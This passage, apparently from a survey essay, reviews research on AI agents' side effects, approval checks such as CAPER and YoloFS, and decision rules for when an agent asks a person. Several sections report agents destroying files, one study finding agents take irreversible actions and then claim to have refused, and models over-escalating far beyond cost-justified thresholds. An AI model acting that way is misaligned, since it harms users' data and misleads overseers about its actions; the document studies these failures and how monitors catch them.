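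In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly by comparing agents with no predictions, agents that could consult a prediction but ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on the prediction. On office-style computer tasks, the compulsory check improved all four models' compliance with safety rules by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but it used more than six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On simulated household tasks, the share of attempts that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for the other three.

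Predictions helped much less when consulting them was optional. Two of the four models followed the rules slightly less well on the computer tasks when they could consult predictions. The models usually changed their action after reading a prediction, but the new action was seldom safer.

The predictions were also weak on dangerous steps. Most steps in a task are harmless, so a model can achieve high accuracy by nearly always predicting that nothing will go wrong, while missing many of the dangerous ones. Predictions were worse for risks several steps ahead. Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit must come from something other than foresight, perhaps from making the agent reconsider.

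### Running the command first

On a computer, an agent can often run a command on a copy and look at the result, which is better than predicting it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called CAPER around this idea.

The main example is the command "make clean && make", which programmers use to remove the products of an earlier build and then build the program again. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command removes. In one project the Makefile deletes only the folder of build products, while in another it deletes the source code and the record of past versions. The user's request and the agent's command are identical in both projects, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading the command.

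CAPER works on a project inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Before each command, it saves a snapshot of the container. It then runs the command there with the network disconnected, records what the command asks the operating system to do, and withholds the output from the agent. The raw recording has a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, which is far too long to be useful, so a program condenses it into an *effects report* of about one kilobyte. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted network connections, output, and any passwords or keys that were read. For small text files, it shows how the contents changed. It also records which program caused each effect and how much the report leaves out.

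The approver is a language model separate from the agent. It receives the effects report, the command, the user's request and the conversation so far, and judges whether the effects fall within what the user asked for. If it allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output, so the command runs only once. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

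In one test, a user asked the agent to update a database with the command "make migrate", which also secretly deleted three tables. The effects report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data had been lost without a backup. The agent then read the underlying script, made a backup, and ran only the update step.

CAPER has no novelty score. The approver compares each effect with the request, however common or rare the effect is. CAPER also has no step for asking a person a question, although its effects report is what an agent would need to ask a good one.

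Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks, SABER and their own YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm, such as leaking a password. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step, in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, and in 6.7% with CAPER. In the 102 dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these tasks with no approval step, in 62.7% with Claude Code's built-in classifier, and in 7.8% with CAPER.

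This protection lowered the share of SABER tasks completed safely from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with CAPER. The agent declined tasks or paused to consult the user more often. SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, so it's hard to say how many of these interruptions were unnecessary.

### Predicted effects against observed effects

Each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext has a harmless version with the same request and command, but with a tool that does no hidden damage. An approver that blocks the harmless version has raised a false alarm. This allowed Wu and colleagues to give the same approver different kinds of evidence and measure how often it raised false alarms and how often it approved dangerous tasks.

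| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the comparison of file contents | 13.7% | 2.9% |

The predictions came from a language model that could read the command and the files it referred to. They appear to have prevented slightly more harm than observation did, but the difference is only four tasks out of 102, and each task ran once. The approver raised far more false alarms with predicted effects, blocking 63 of the 102 harmless twins, compared with one when it used observed effects.

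Some tools were compiled programs that the predicting model could not read, and the approver blocked all the harmless ones. It also blocked about half of the twins whose tools were readable scripts. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. This seems right, because reading a script can show what it will probably do, but an approver that isn't sure will tend to be cautious. If the agent asked a person each time instead of being blocked, relying on predicted effects would lead to many questions about harmless commands.

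Better evidence did not make up for poor judgement. When a weaker language model was the approver, observed effects reduced false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. More context did not always help. When the stronger approver saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request, 1.0% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked no twins. Perhaps the conversation made some harmful effects look like part of the job. But this result probably depends on the benchmark, where the damage always falls on a file that the request does not mention. An approver that cannot see the request cannot tell when the user wants a file deleted.

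### Who should look at the effects?

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the reports of file damage described earlier, built a file system, YoloFS, that shows the agent observed effects instead. It keeps all of an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After every command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of what changed, so the agent can restore an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task.

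Agents did less well when Wu and colleagues ran the same approach on their larger benchmark. Harm occurred in 3 of the 66 dangerous tasks where the agent undid at least one change, and in 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing. The overall rate of harm was 35.3%, compared with 7.8% for CAPER. An agent may not be the best judge of the effects of a command it has just chosen.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because Wu and colleagues measured the changes waiting for the user's review, and a careful user could still have rejected them. But the user reviews them at the end of the session, when there may be a long list to check. In Zhong and colleagues' own tests on 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer user interactions than ordinary permission prompts, and agents succeeded just as often.

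YoloFS asks the user in advance about effects that it cannot undo. For example, if a program tries to read the user's private login key, YoloFS stops it and asks the user, because restoring a snapshot cannot undo a read.

### What novelty cannot tell an agent

Most new effects are harmless. Every project creates new files, and users would not tolerate an agent that asked about each one. The passing hands and table clutter that set off the distance score in the robot tests were also new but harmless. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that a scene can look unfamiliar to a robot when nothing has failed and that, conversely, a robot can act confidently while making no progress.

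Familiar effects can also be harmful. Clean-up agents often delete large old folders, and if an agent has done so 50 times, deleting the colleague's cache will not seem new. So it matters a great deal whether the known examples are effects the agent has *seen* or effects somebody has *approved*. Logs of past actions are much easier to collect than approvals, but the absence of a complaint doesn't show that everyone was happy. In the damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user found out, 10% of users found out only later and 8% apparently never did. An agent that learned from such logs would treat some damage as normal. Learning from approvals avoids this problem, but the agent still has to judge how far each approval extends.

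An agent also can't rehearse everything. CAPER can restore files inside its container, but it can't undo an email or a payment, so it disconnects the network. A command that depends on a remote service may then fail before it reaches the step that would cause the side effect. Wu and colleagues suggest routing network traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a dummy reply, but that reply can't show what the real service would have done. A malicious program might detect the rehearsal and do nothing harmful until the rehearsal ends. CAPER checks only commands typed to the operating system, so it would not rehearse an agent's direct edit to a settings file.

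Robots have even less opportunity to rehearse, because nobody can restore a room from a snapshot after a vase breaks. A robot has to rely on uncertain predictions of its effects, unless it can try a movement gently and stop.

Finally, a detector cannot score a change that its description of the world leaves out. When Wu and colleagues removed the comparison of file contents from the effects report, harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10, while harmful deletions stayed about the same. Deletions were still obvious from the list of files, but an overwrite appeared only as a change in file size.

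Learned world models have this weakness too, and it is harder to notice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model trained to predict reward may discard facts that are irrelevant to reward but necessary for safety. If a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, its model may leave out the vase.

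## When is a possible side effect worth an interruption?

When an agent finds an effect that nobody has approved, it has to decide whether to interrupt someone to ask about it. On the server, it can delete the colleague's cache, ask her first, or leave the cache alone and spend nine hours compressing the old archive. The best choice depends on the probability *q* that the effect is unacceptable, the harm *H* if it is, the burden *b* of the detour and the burden *c* of asking.

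If the agent deletes the cache, the expected loss is *qH*. If it takes the detour, the loss is *b* whatever the colleague thinks. If it asks first, the loss is *c*, plus *b* if she refuses and the agent has to take the detour, so the expected loss is *c* + *qb*. (This assumes that she always answers correctly, which real approvers don't.) Suppose that, in some common unit, *H* is 100, *b* is 10 and *c* is 1.

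| Probability that the effect is unacceptable | Act | Ask | Detour | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 10 | Act |
| 5% | 5 | 1.5 | 10 | Ask |
| 50% | 50 | 6 | 10 | Ask |
| 95% | 95 | 10.5 | 10 | Detour |

Asking is cheaper than acting when *c* + *qb* < *qH*, or

*q* > *c* / (*H* − *b*) = 1/90, about 1.1%.

It is cheaper than the detour when *c* + *qb* < *b*, or

*q* < 1 − *c*/*b* = 90%.

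So the agent should ask whenever *q* is between about 1.1% and 90%. This range is wide because *c* is small. As *c* rises, the range shrinks from both ends, until the two limits meet at 10% when *c* = 9. If *c* is above 9, the agent should never ask. It should delete the cache when *q* is below 10% and take the detour otherwise. If there is no detour, *b* is the loss from giving up on the task.

This way of choosing between acting and asking predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, opened the calendar if it was high, and asked if it was in between. The two thresholds depended on how much harm acting, asking or doing nothing could do, which could change with the situation.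 For example, an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. The same calculation applies to side effects, although LookOut's uncertainty was about the user's goal.

This calculation treats an answer only as information, but sometimes the answer also gives the agent permission. If an agent is 99.5% sure that the colleague wouldn't mind, the rule favours deleting the files without asking, even though they belong to her. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists a change in what the agent is authorised to do as one of the things that can make a question worthwhile. The expected-cost rule therefore seems best suited to effects that the agent already has some discretion over.

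### What irreversibility changes

Suppose last night's backup includes the cache, and restoring it would cost 2. If the agent deletes the cache and the colleague objects, the agent can restore it, but that fills the disk again, so the agent must also compress the archive, at a cost of 10. A wrong guess now costs 12 instead of 100, and asking has a lower expected cost than acting only if *q* is above 1/(12 − 10), or 50%. In general, if a question costs *c* and undoing an effect costs *r*, the threshold is *c*/*r*, so the agent should never ask about an effect when *r* is less than *c*.

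Some assistants adjust their questions in this way. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for answering ambiguous questions, with and without a simulated user who could correct a wrong answer. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of clarifications needed by the researchers' own method, which estimates what each question is worth, but increased it for the other methods.

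Undoing a change can be harder than it looks, however. *Can You Undo It?* sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write it back without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing can cause another side effect. In all eight tests where someone edited a file after the agent had, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work. A program that merged the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but had to leave the file as it was if both edits were on the same line.

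*H* should also include the options that an irreversible step removes. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that such a step, taken early in a long task, can limit every later correction.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a related idea from economics, *quasi-option value*, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't undo clearing it. Clearing the forest now therefore has to be better than waiting to learn more, as well as better than preserving it forever. The server agent faces the same stricter test. If it had no way to ask, it should delete the cache whenever *q* was below 10%. Because it can ask, it should delete the cache without asking only when *q* is below 1.1%. But delay is worthwhile only if somebody can learn something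 from it. If the colleague has left and nobody else knows what the files are for, waiting until morning won't help.

### Why a novelty score is not a probability

A novelty detector's score does not measure *q*, and many detectors don't measure novelty well either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common distance score was barely better than chance at recognising that the dogs were new, because training had not required the classifier to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Li and colleagues argue that such scores measure whether an input looks atypical to the model or leaves it unsure which label to choose, not whether the input is new.

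Even a perfect novelty detector would not estimate how likely people are to object. As the earlier example with 107 questions showed, a flagged action is less likely to be unacceptable when unacceptable actions are rare. If only one action in 1,000 were unacceptable, an action flagged by that check would have about a 0.8% chance of being unacceptable, and the agent in the cache example should go ahead without asking.

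To turn a score into a probability, the agent needs a record of how often people objected to effects with similar scores. It could then check its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Calibration alone is not enough because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, a constant guess equal to the average rate is perfectly calibrated. If people object to 5% of effects and the agent assigns 5% to every effect, its estimates are calibrated, but with the figures above it will ask about everything.

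### What is an answer worth?

The three-option rule covers one question and one decision. For longer plans, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, developed a more general method. The agent starts with probabilities for the different ways the world might be, including what people want, and works out the best plan given those probabilities. For each possible answer to a question, it updates the probabilities and works out the best plan again. The gain from that answer is

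value of the new plan − value of the old plan,

with both values calculated from the *updated* probabilities. The expected gain is the average over possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The agent asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting its cost, as long as the result is positive.

The agent should judge both its original plan and its new one by what it knows after the answer. If the colleague says she needs the cache, her answer saves the agent from a much worse plan, but a simple before-and-after comparison would make the question look like a mistake because the agent's prospects are now worse than it had thought. Suppose *q* is 5%, so that without an answer the agent would delete the cache. A refusal lets it switch from a plan that costs 100 to one that costs 10, a gain of 90, while permission changes nothing. The expected gain is 5% of 90, or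 4.5, which is well above the cost of asking. If *q* is 95%, the agent would otherwise take the detour, and only permission, which has a 5% chance, would change its plan. The expected gain is 5% of 10, or 0.5, so the question isn't worth asking. These decisions match those in the table.

Cohn and colleagues prove that the method chooses the best question when the agent can ask exactly one question, at its current position, and settles on a plan after the answer that it never changes. They also tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, a grid of nine squares, the agent knew which squares were harmful but not how reliably each movement worked. The question the method chose increased the average reward by 0.72, compared with 0.38 for a random question and 0.74 for the best single question chosen with hindsight.

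The method still chose good questions when the researchers broke these conditions, but it could misjudge the questions' value. In one test, the agent valued an answer at 0.021 because it didn't expect to receive more information after asking. The answer was worth only 0.016 when the agent received one extra fact and 0.012 when it received two. Such an agent would interrupt people for answers it was about to learn anyway.

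In the grid, the average gain rose from 0.72 to 0.87 when the agent waited to ask until an answer could change its very next action. On the server, the agent might clear the user's temporary files first and ask about the cache only if it still needed the space. But this assumes that the colleague replies at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study people who are available only some of the time. They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, so that the person can reply while it works.

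In their model, the agent can also look for the answer itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the folder contains a note on how long the results took to compute, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the note if it exists. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance, so at some point asking becomes the better option. Whether to ask also depends on what else the person has to answer, since one agent's question can delay another's. In 864 simulated cases, a method that took these delays into account cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

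Language models can roughly estimate the probabilities and values that these calculations need. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a model estimate what the user might want, simulate the possible replies to a question, and ask only if the expected benefit outweighed the burden of asking. They compared this with asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. The same threshold applies to a guess about an animal, worth 1 point in their test, and a medical diagnosis, worth 10. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

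*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports a less favourable result. A rule of this kind scored about 3 to 4 points lower than a policy with a fixed budget of questions, with the same burden on the user. But the rule didn't estimate how much a question would improve the outcome, which is the feature that makes the approach attractive. It measured how much the question would increase the agent's confidence about what the user meant. Both studies concern incomplete or ambiguous requests. They show that models can do this sort of calculation, but not that models can estimate how much a colleague would mind losing her files.

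### Do language models escalate at the right point?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models weigh confidence and cost sensibly. They prove that an agent with accurate probabilities should escalate whenever its probability of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If an error is four times as bad as a question, the threshold is 75%. This is the lower limit of the three-option rule with *b* set to zero, because in their model the person who receives the question makes the decision. They also prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected loss. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points behaves as if the threshold were 65%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a similar formula, but replaces the 1 with the probability that whoever the agent asks is right.

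The main tests used real human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and films. A model predicted, for example, whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. To separate a model's caution from its confidence, the researchers told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, such as by stating that 91% of applicants with a high credit score were approved. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

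These implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100% across eight models. A threshold over 100% means the model would usually escalate even when it was certain to be right. Size did not predict caution. GPT-5-nano, at 91%, was more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini, at 53%, but in the Qwen family the larger model was more cautious, at 81% compared with 56%.

When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, they found overconfidence in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and type of case. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, so a model that escalated less for some other reason would also look overconfident. Averages could be misleading. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

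Telling a model the penalties for errors and questions helped most when it also had time to reason. The researchers measured how often two of the models chose correctly when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

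Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked calculations that took the accuracy figure from the prompt and compared the expected penalties. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on films, which were not in its training examples. Without the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for an error was four times that for a question. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure.

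This is a serious limitation for side effects, because nobody gives an agent the probability that a colleague will object. The study tests confidence in predictions, and a model could be well calibrated about loan approvals and still be unable to predict which files people care about. The study also used small or older models, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to the leading agents of late 2026.

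Training on outcomes can improve an agent's own estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched whether it eventually completed a simulated household task. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder. As with ReAP's training on robot failures, this training would help with side effects only if researchers also recorded whether people accepted them.

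### When nobody knows the probability

One objection is that an agent can't estimate *q* for an effect that has never happened before. No one has recorded how often colleagues mind losing a folder like this one, and a model that estimates 3% might just as easily have estimated 0.3%.

A very rough estimate of *q* is usually enough when asking is only a small interruption. In the cache example, a *q* of 2% and a *q* of 80% both justify asking. Precision matters more at the lower end, where the agent should ask at 3% but delete at 0.3%. The estimate also has to be more precise as the stakes rise. If *H* were 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.01%, and no agent could reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance. For harms that large, it makes more sense to ask every time.

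Another response is to ignore probabilities and compare worst cases. The worst-case loss is 100 for deleting the cache and 11 for asking (a refusal followed by the detour), while the loss for the detour is always 10. An agent that minimises its worst-case loss would therefore take the detour and never ask, however small the loss from the question itself. Minimax regret, which compares each option with the best choice in hindsight, does favour asking here.

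A fixed list of irreversible actions is simpler and needs no estimate from the agent. *Can You Undo It?* sorts actions into five classes. By default, an agent may freely take actions that have no effect, and must notify someone after taking a restorable one. If it can only compensate for an action's effects, it must ask first unless it has a pre-approved budget. It must also ask before each action that is hard to recover from. An action that the system doesn't recognise counts as irreversible and so needs explicit authorisation, which is a sensible default for unprecedented effects. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that looks for a way to reverse each proposed action and refuses the action if it finds none. This worked relatively well in simple settings such as airline bookings, where it improved the average results of four of the six agents tested.

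There is some evidence that rules like these prevent harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. A gate blocked rollbacks, deletions and similar actions until the agent cited verifiable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced wrongful corrections by about 72%. It makes sense to enforce such a rule outside the model, since *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents sometimes take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

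Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list, and that depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* reports that reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI assistance, agreed with only 75, and chose a more severe class for 67. The list also did not reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 recorded harmless runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data.

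A fixed list also relies on implicit estimates because, as Horvitz noted, thresholds that people set directly imply assumptions about drawbacks and benefits. A rule to ask before every deletion makes sense only if the chance of an objection is usually above *c*/(*H* − *b*), which is probably true of colleagues' folders and false of the user's own temporary files.

The two approaches work better together, with a short list for the most severe harms and estimates for everything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines them in a rule that makes the agent escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if it would exceed a spending limit. Deletion is on the list, so the agent would ask before deleting the cache. For side effects, however, the agent needs to estimate the chance that the user would object, rather than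 the chance of success. An agent that reorganised all of a user's folders while looking for one document could be confident of finding it, spend nothing and be able to put every file back, so the rule would not make it ask.

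## Which effects should it ask about when questions are limited?

The calculation in the last section weighs one doubtful effect at a time. Most tasks raise several at once, and the value of one answer depends on the others. For example, permission to move a box is useless if the agent may not open the only door behind it. Zhang and colleagues (2018) show how an agent can choose what to ask about when it may interrupt the user only once and mention only a few things.

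They model the agent's surroundings as a *factored Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action. In a factored process, each state is a combination of features, such as where the robot is, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. A *policy* specifies the agent's action in every state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it.

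The agent knows this entire model, but treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. The best policy that changes no locked or unknown feature is the *safely optimal* one. Zhang and colleagues find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints. If *x*(*s*, *a*) is how often the agent expects to take action *a* in state *s*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for doing so, the program maximises

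Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*),

with *x*(*s*, *a*) fixed at zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. No reward can outweigh that constraint, whereas a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty.

### Which answers could change the plan?

The paper's main example is an office where a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other route goes through a room full of boxes and requires opening a door on the far side. The robot can walk around the boxes, or shorten the trip by moving the first or second box, either of which might hold something fragile. The office also has a third box and another closed door. The robot doesn't know whether it may change any of these things.

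Its best route depends on what the user would forbid.

| Off limits | Best route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move the first box, open the door | First box, door |
| Carpet, first box | Move the second box, open the door | Second box, door |
| Carpet, both boxes | Walk around the boxes, open the door | Door |

Zhang and colleagues call these four routes *dominating policies*, meaning that each is the safely optimal policy for some possible set of answers. A feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it. The carpet, the door and the first two boxes are relevant.

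The third box and the other closed door are irrelevant. The best route leaves both alone whatever the user says about the rest of the office, so neither a yes nor a no would change what the robot does. Even if the third box held the most valuable object in the building, the robot would have no reason to ask about it. A novelty detector could not distinguish this box from the first, because both are equally unfamiliar. On the server, a colleague's three-kilobyte settings file would also be irrelevant, since deleting it would not help to free 200 gigabytes.

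An algorithm called DomPolicies finds the relevant features without examining every combination of unknowns. It first assumes that the user would allow everything, and finds the route across the carpet. That makes the carpet relevant, so the algorithm next assumes that the carpet is locked. The best route now moves the first box and opens the door, which adds two more relevant features. The algorithm keeps locking different combinations of the features it has found until it has tried every combination.

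DomPolicies can skip many combinations of locked and free features, because if the best route under some restrictions doesn't touch a feature, locking that feature too doesn't change the best route. The four relevant features in the office have 16 possible combinations, but DomPolicies solves only five planning problems: the four in the table, and one with both the carpet and the door locked, which has no route.

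Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every dominating policy. In the worst case, the work doubles with each additional relevant feature, so 20 relevant features could require about a million plans. Irrelevant unknowns don't increase that number, which helps in an office where most objects are far from the robot's path.

### Choosing a question by its worst case

The user may still be unwilling to discuss every relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues let the agent ask one question that names *k* features, and the user answers for each feature separately. For example, if the agent asks about moving two boxes, the user might let it move only the first.

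The agent chooses which *k* features to ask about by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is how much better the agent would have done by asking a different question about the same number of features. This depends on what the user would allow, which the agent doesn't know. The agent therefore finds each question's largest possible regret and picks the question for which this is smallest.

Suppose the robot already has a safe detour worth −10. Crossing the carpet is worth −2, going through the door −7, and going through the door after moving a box −4. (Higher is better, so the carpet route is the best of the four.)

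| The robot asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only the door is free: −10 instead of −7 | 3 |
| Door | Only the carpet is free: −10 instead of −2 | 8 |
| Box | Only the carpet is free: −10 instead of −2 | 8 |
| Carpet and door | Only the door and box are free: −7 instead of −4 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | Only the door and box are free: −10 instead of −4 | 6 |
| Door and box | Only the carpet is free: −10 instead of −2 | 8 |

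The robot should ask about the carpet if it can name one feature, and about the carpet and the door if it can name two. The second feature is useful even though the maximum regret is 3 in both cases. The robot compares a one-feature question only with other one-feature questions, and none of those could have made the route that needs both the door and the box available. Compared with knowing everything the user would allow, the robot could lose as much as 6 after asking about the carpet alone, but at most 3 after asking about the carpet and the door.

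Minimax regret is useful when nobody can estimate how likely the user is to allow each side effect, but it can pick the worse question when estimates are available. Suppose permission to dirty the carpet would gain the robot 8 points and permission to open the door would gain it 3. Minimax regret would have the robot ask about the carpet, where more points are at stake. But if the user is 10% likely to allow the first and 90% likely to allow the second, the expected gains are 0.8 and 2.7, so the robot should ask about the door. A method that weighs the possible replies by their probability, like the one Dong and colleagues use, would take this into account. Asking about the carpet is better only if permission for it is more than three-eighths as likely as permission for the door.

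With ten relevant features and four to name, there are 210 possible questions, and larger problems soon have too many to check one by one. The researchers' second algorithm, MMRQ-*k*, uses two shortcuts. Suppose it starts with the question about the door. The worst case for this question is the route across the carpet, so the algorithm adds the carpet to a pool of features worth considering. It then evaluates the question about the carpet. The worst case for that question is the door route, and the door is already in the pool, so the algorithm has nothing to add and can stop. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best question about features in such a pool is the best overall.

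The other shortcut rules out questions without evaluating them. If the door question does badly because it leaves the carpet unsettled, any other one-feature question that leaves the carpet unsettled must do at least as badly, so the algorithm can eliminate the box question.

### When does careful selection help?

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-*k* on a simulated six-by-six grid with ten carpets placed at random. The robot started in one corner and had to reach a switch in the opposite one. Stepping on a carpet carried no penalty, while stepping on any other square carried a random penalty of up to 1, so the robot always had a reason to seek permission to cross the carpets. Two edges of the grid were always free of carpets, which guaranteed at least one safe path. In each of 1,500 trials, the robot asked one question before it moved.

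MMRQ-*k* found a minimax-regret question every time, as the proof guarantees, and took far less computation than checking every question. It was also compared with methods that need less computation. One was a greedy heuristic, adapted from earlier work on recommender systems, that builds a question by repeatedly adding the features needed for whichever route would reduce the regret most. Others picked features at random, either from the relevant ones or from all the unknown ones.

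When the robot could name only one or two carpets, the greedy heuristic usually did about as well as MMRQ-*k*. Every method did well when the robot could name nearly all of them, because few had to be left out. MMRQ-*k* helped most between these extremes, and its advantage was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could name four.

The greedy heuristic goes wrong by focusing on the most attractive route. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, there are three carpets and the robot can ask about two. The heuristic asks about both carpets on the best route, which leaves a worst-case regret of 10. Replacing one of them with the third carpet reduces that regret to 1. The same problem occurred with the revertible doors described earlier. The heuristic asked two things about the same door, while MMRQ-*k* asked about the door and the carpet, since closing a door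 takes only one extra step.

The researchers also gave each feature a probability of being free and measured average regret instead of worst-case regret. MMRQ-*k* still did better than the greedy heuristic unless that probability was very low or very high. Questions rarely help when the user refuses almost everything, and the greedy heuristic's optimistic assumptions are justified if the user allows almost everything.

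### Finding any safe plan at all

The 2018 method, MMRQ-*k*, improves on a safe plan that the agent already has. The 2020 sequel covers the case where the agent has no safe plan. The agent asks questions until it finds one or proves that none exists, and it aims to keep the average number of questions as low as possible. It starts with a probability that each feature is free, asks about one feature at a time, and can use each answer to choose the next question. If it finds a safe plan and the user is still willing to answer, it can then use MMRQ-*k* to look for a better one.

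One of the paper's examples has three relevant features, which could be a rug, a gate and a crate. To reach the switch, the robot must cross the rug and then either open the gate or move the crate. The user is 50% likely to allow crossing the rug and 60% likely to allow each of the other two actions.

Asking about the rug first takes an average of 1.7 questions, because half the time the user says no, which settles the matter and lets the robot stop at once. Asking first about whatever the user is most likely to allow, here the gate or the crate, takes an average of 2.24.

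Zhang and colleagues turn this observation into a general method. No safe plan exists if every route contains something locked, so a refusal makes progress by closing routes. To measure progress from permissions, they borrow the idea of an *irreducible infeasible set* from linear programming. This is a minimal blockade, a set of features that would block every route if all were locked but would leave some route open if any one were free. In the example, the rug is one blockade, and the gate and the crate together are another. Once the user has allowed something in every blockade, a safe plan exists.

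Their simpler heuristic scores each feature by its expected progress towards both outcomes. If *p* is the probability that the feature is free, the score is

*p* × (share of remaining blockades it would break) + (1 − *p*) × (share of remaining routes it would close).

The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2, or 0.75. The gate and the crate each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.5, so the robot asks about the rug.

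This heuristic can ask questions in an inefficient order when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the user is 90% likely to allow the rug but 10% likely to allow the gate or the crate. There is probably no safe plan, and the quickest way to prove that is to ask about the gate and then the crate, which takes 2.09 questions on average. The heuristic still starts with the rug and needs an average of 2.71. A second heuristic avoids this by estimating how many more questions each outcome would need and weighting those estimates by how likely the outcome is.

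In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Finding that strategy is slow because each relevant feature can be free, locked or still unknown, which gives up to 4.8 million situations for 14 features. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question, while the heuristics took a small fraction of that. Simpler rules were competitive only when the user was likely to allow nearly everything or nearly nothing. In a larger grid with 40 carpets, the robot had five seconds to look for routes and blockades before each question. The second heuristic still came closest to an imaginary robot that knew all the answers in advance and only had to confirm the ones it needed.

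### What the robot has to know already

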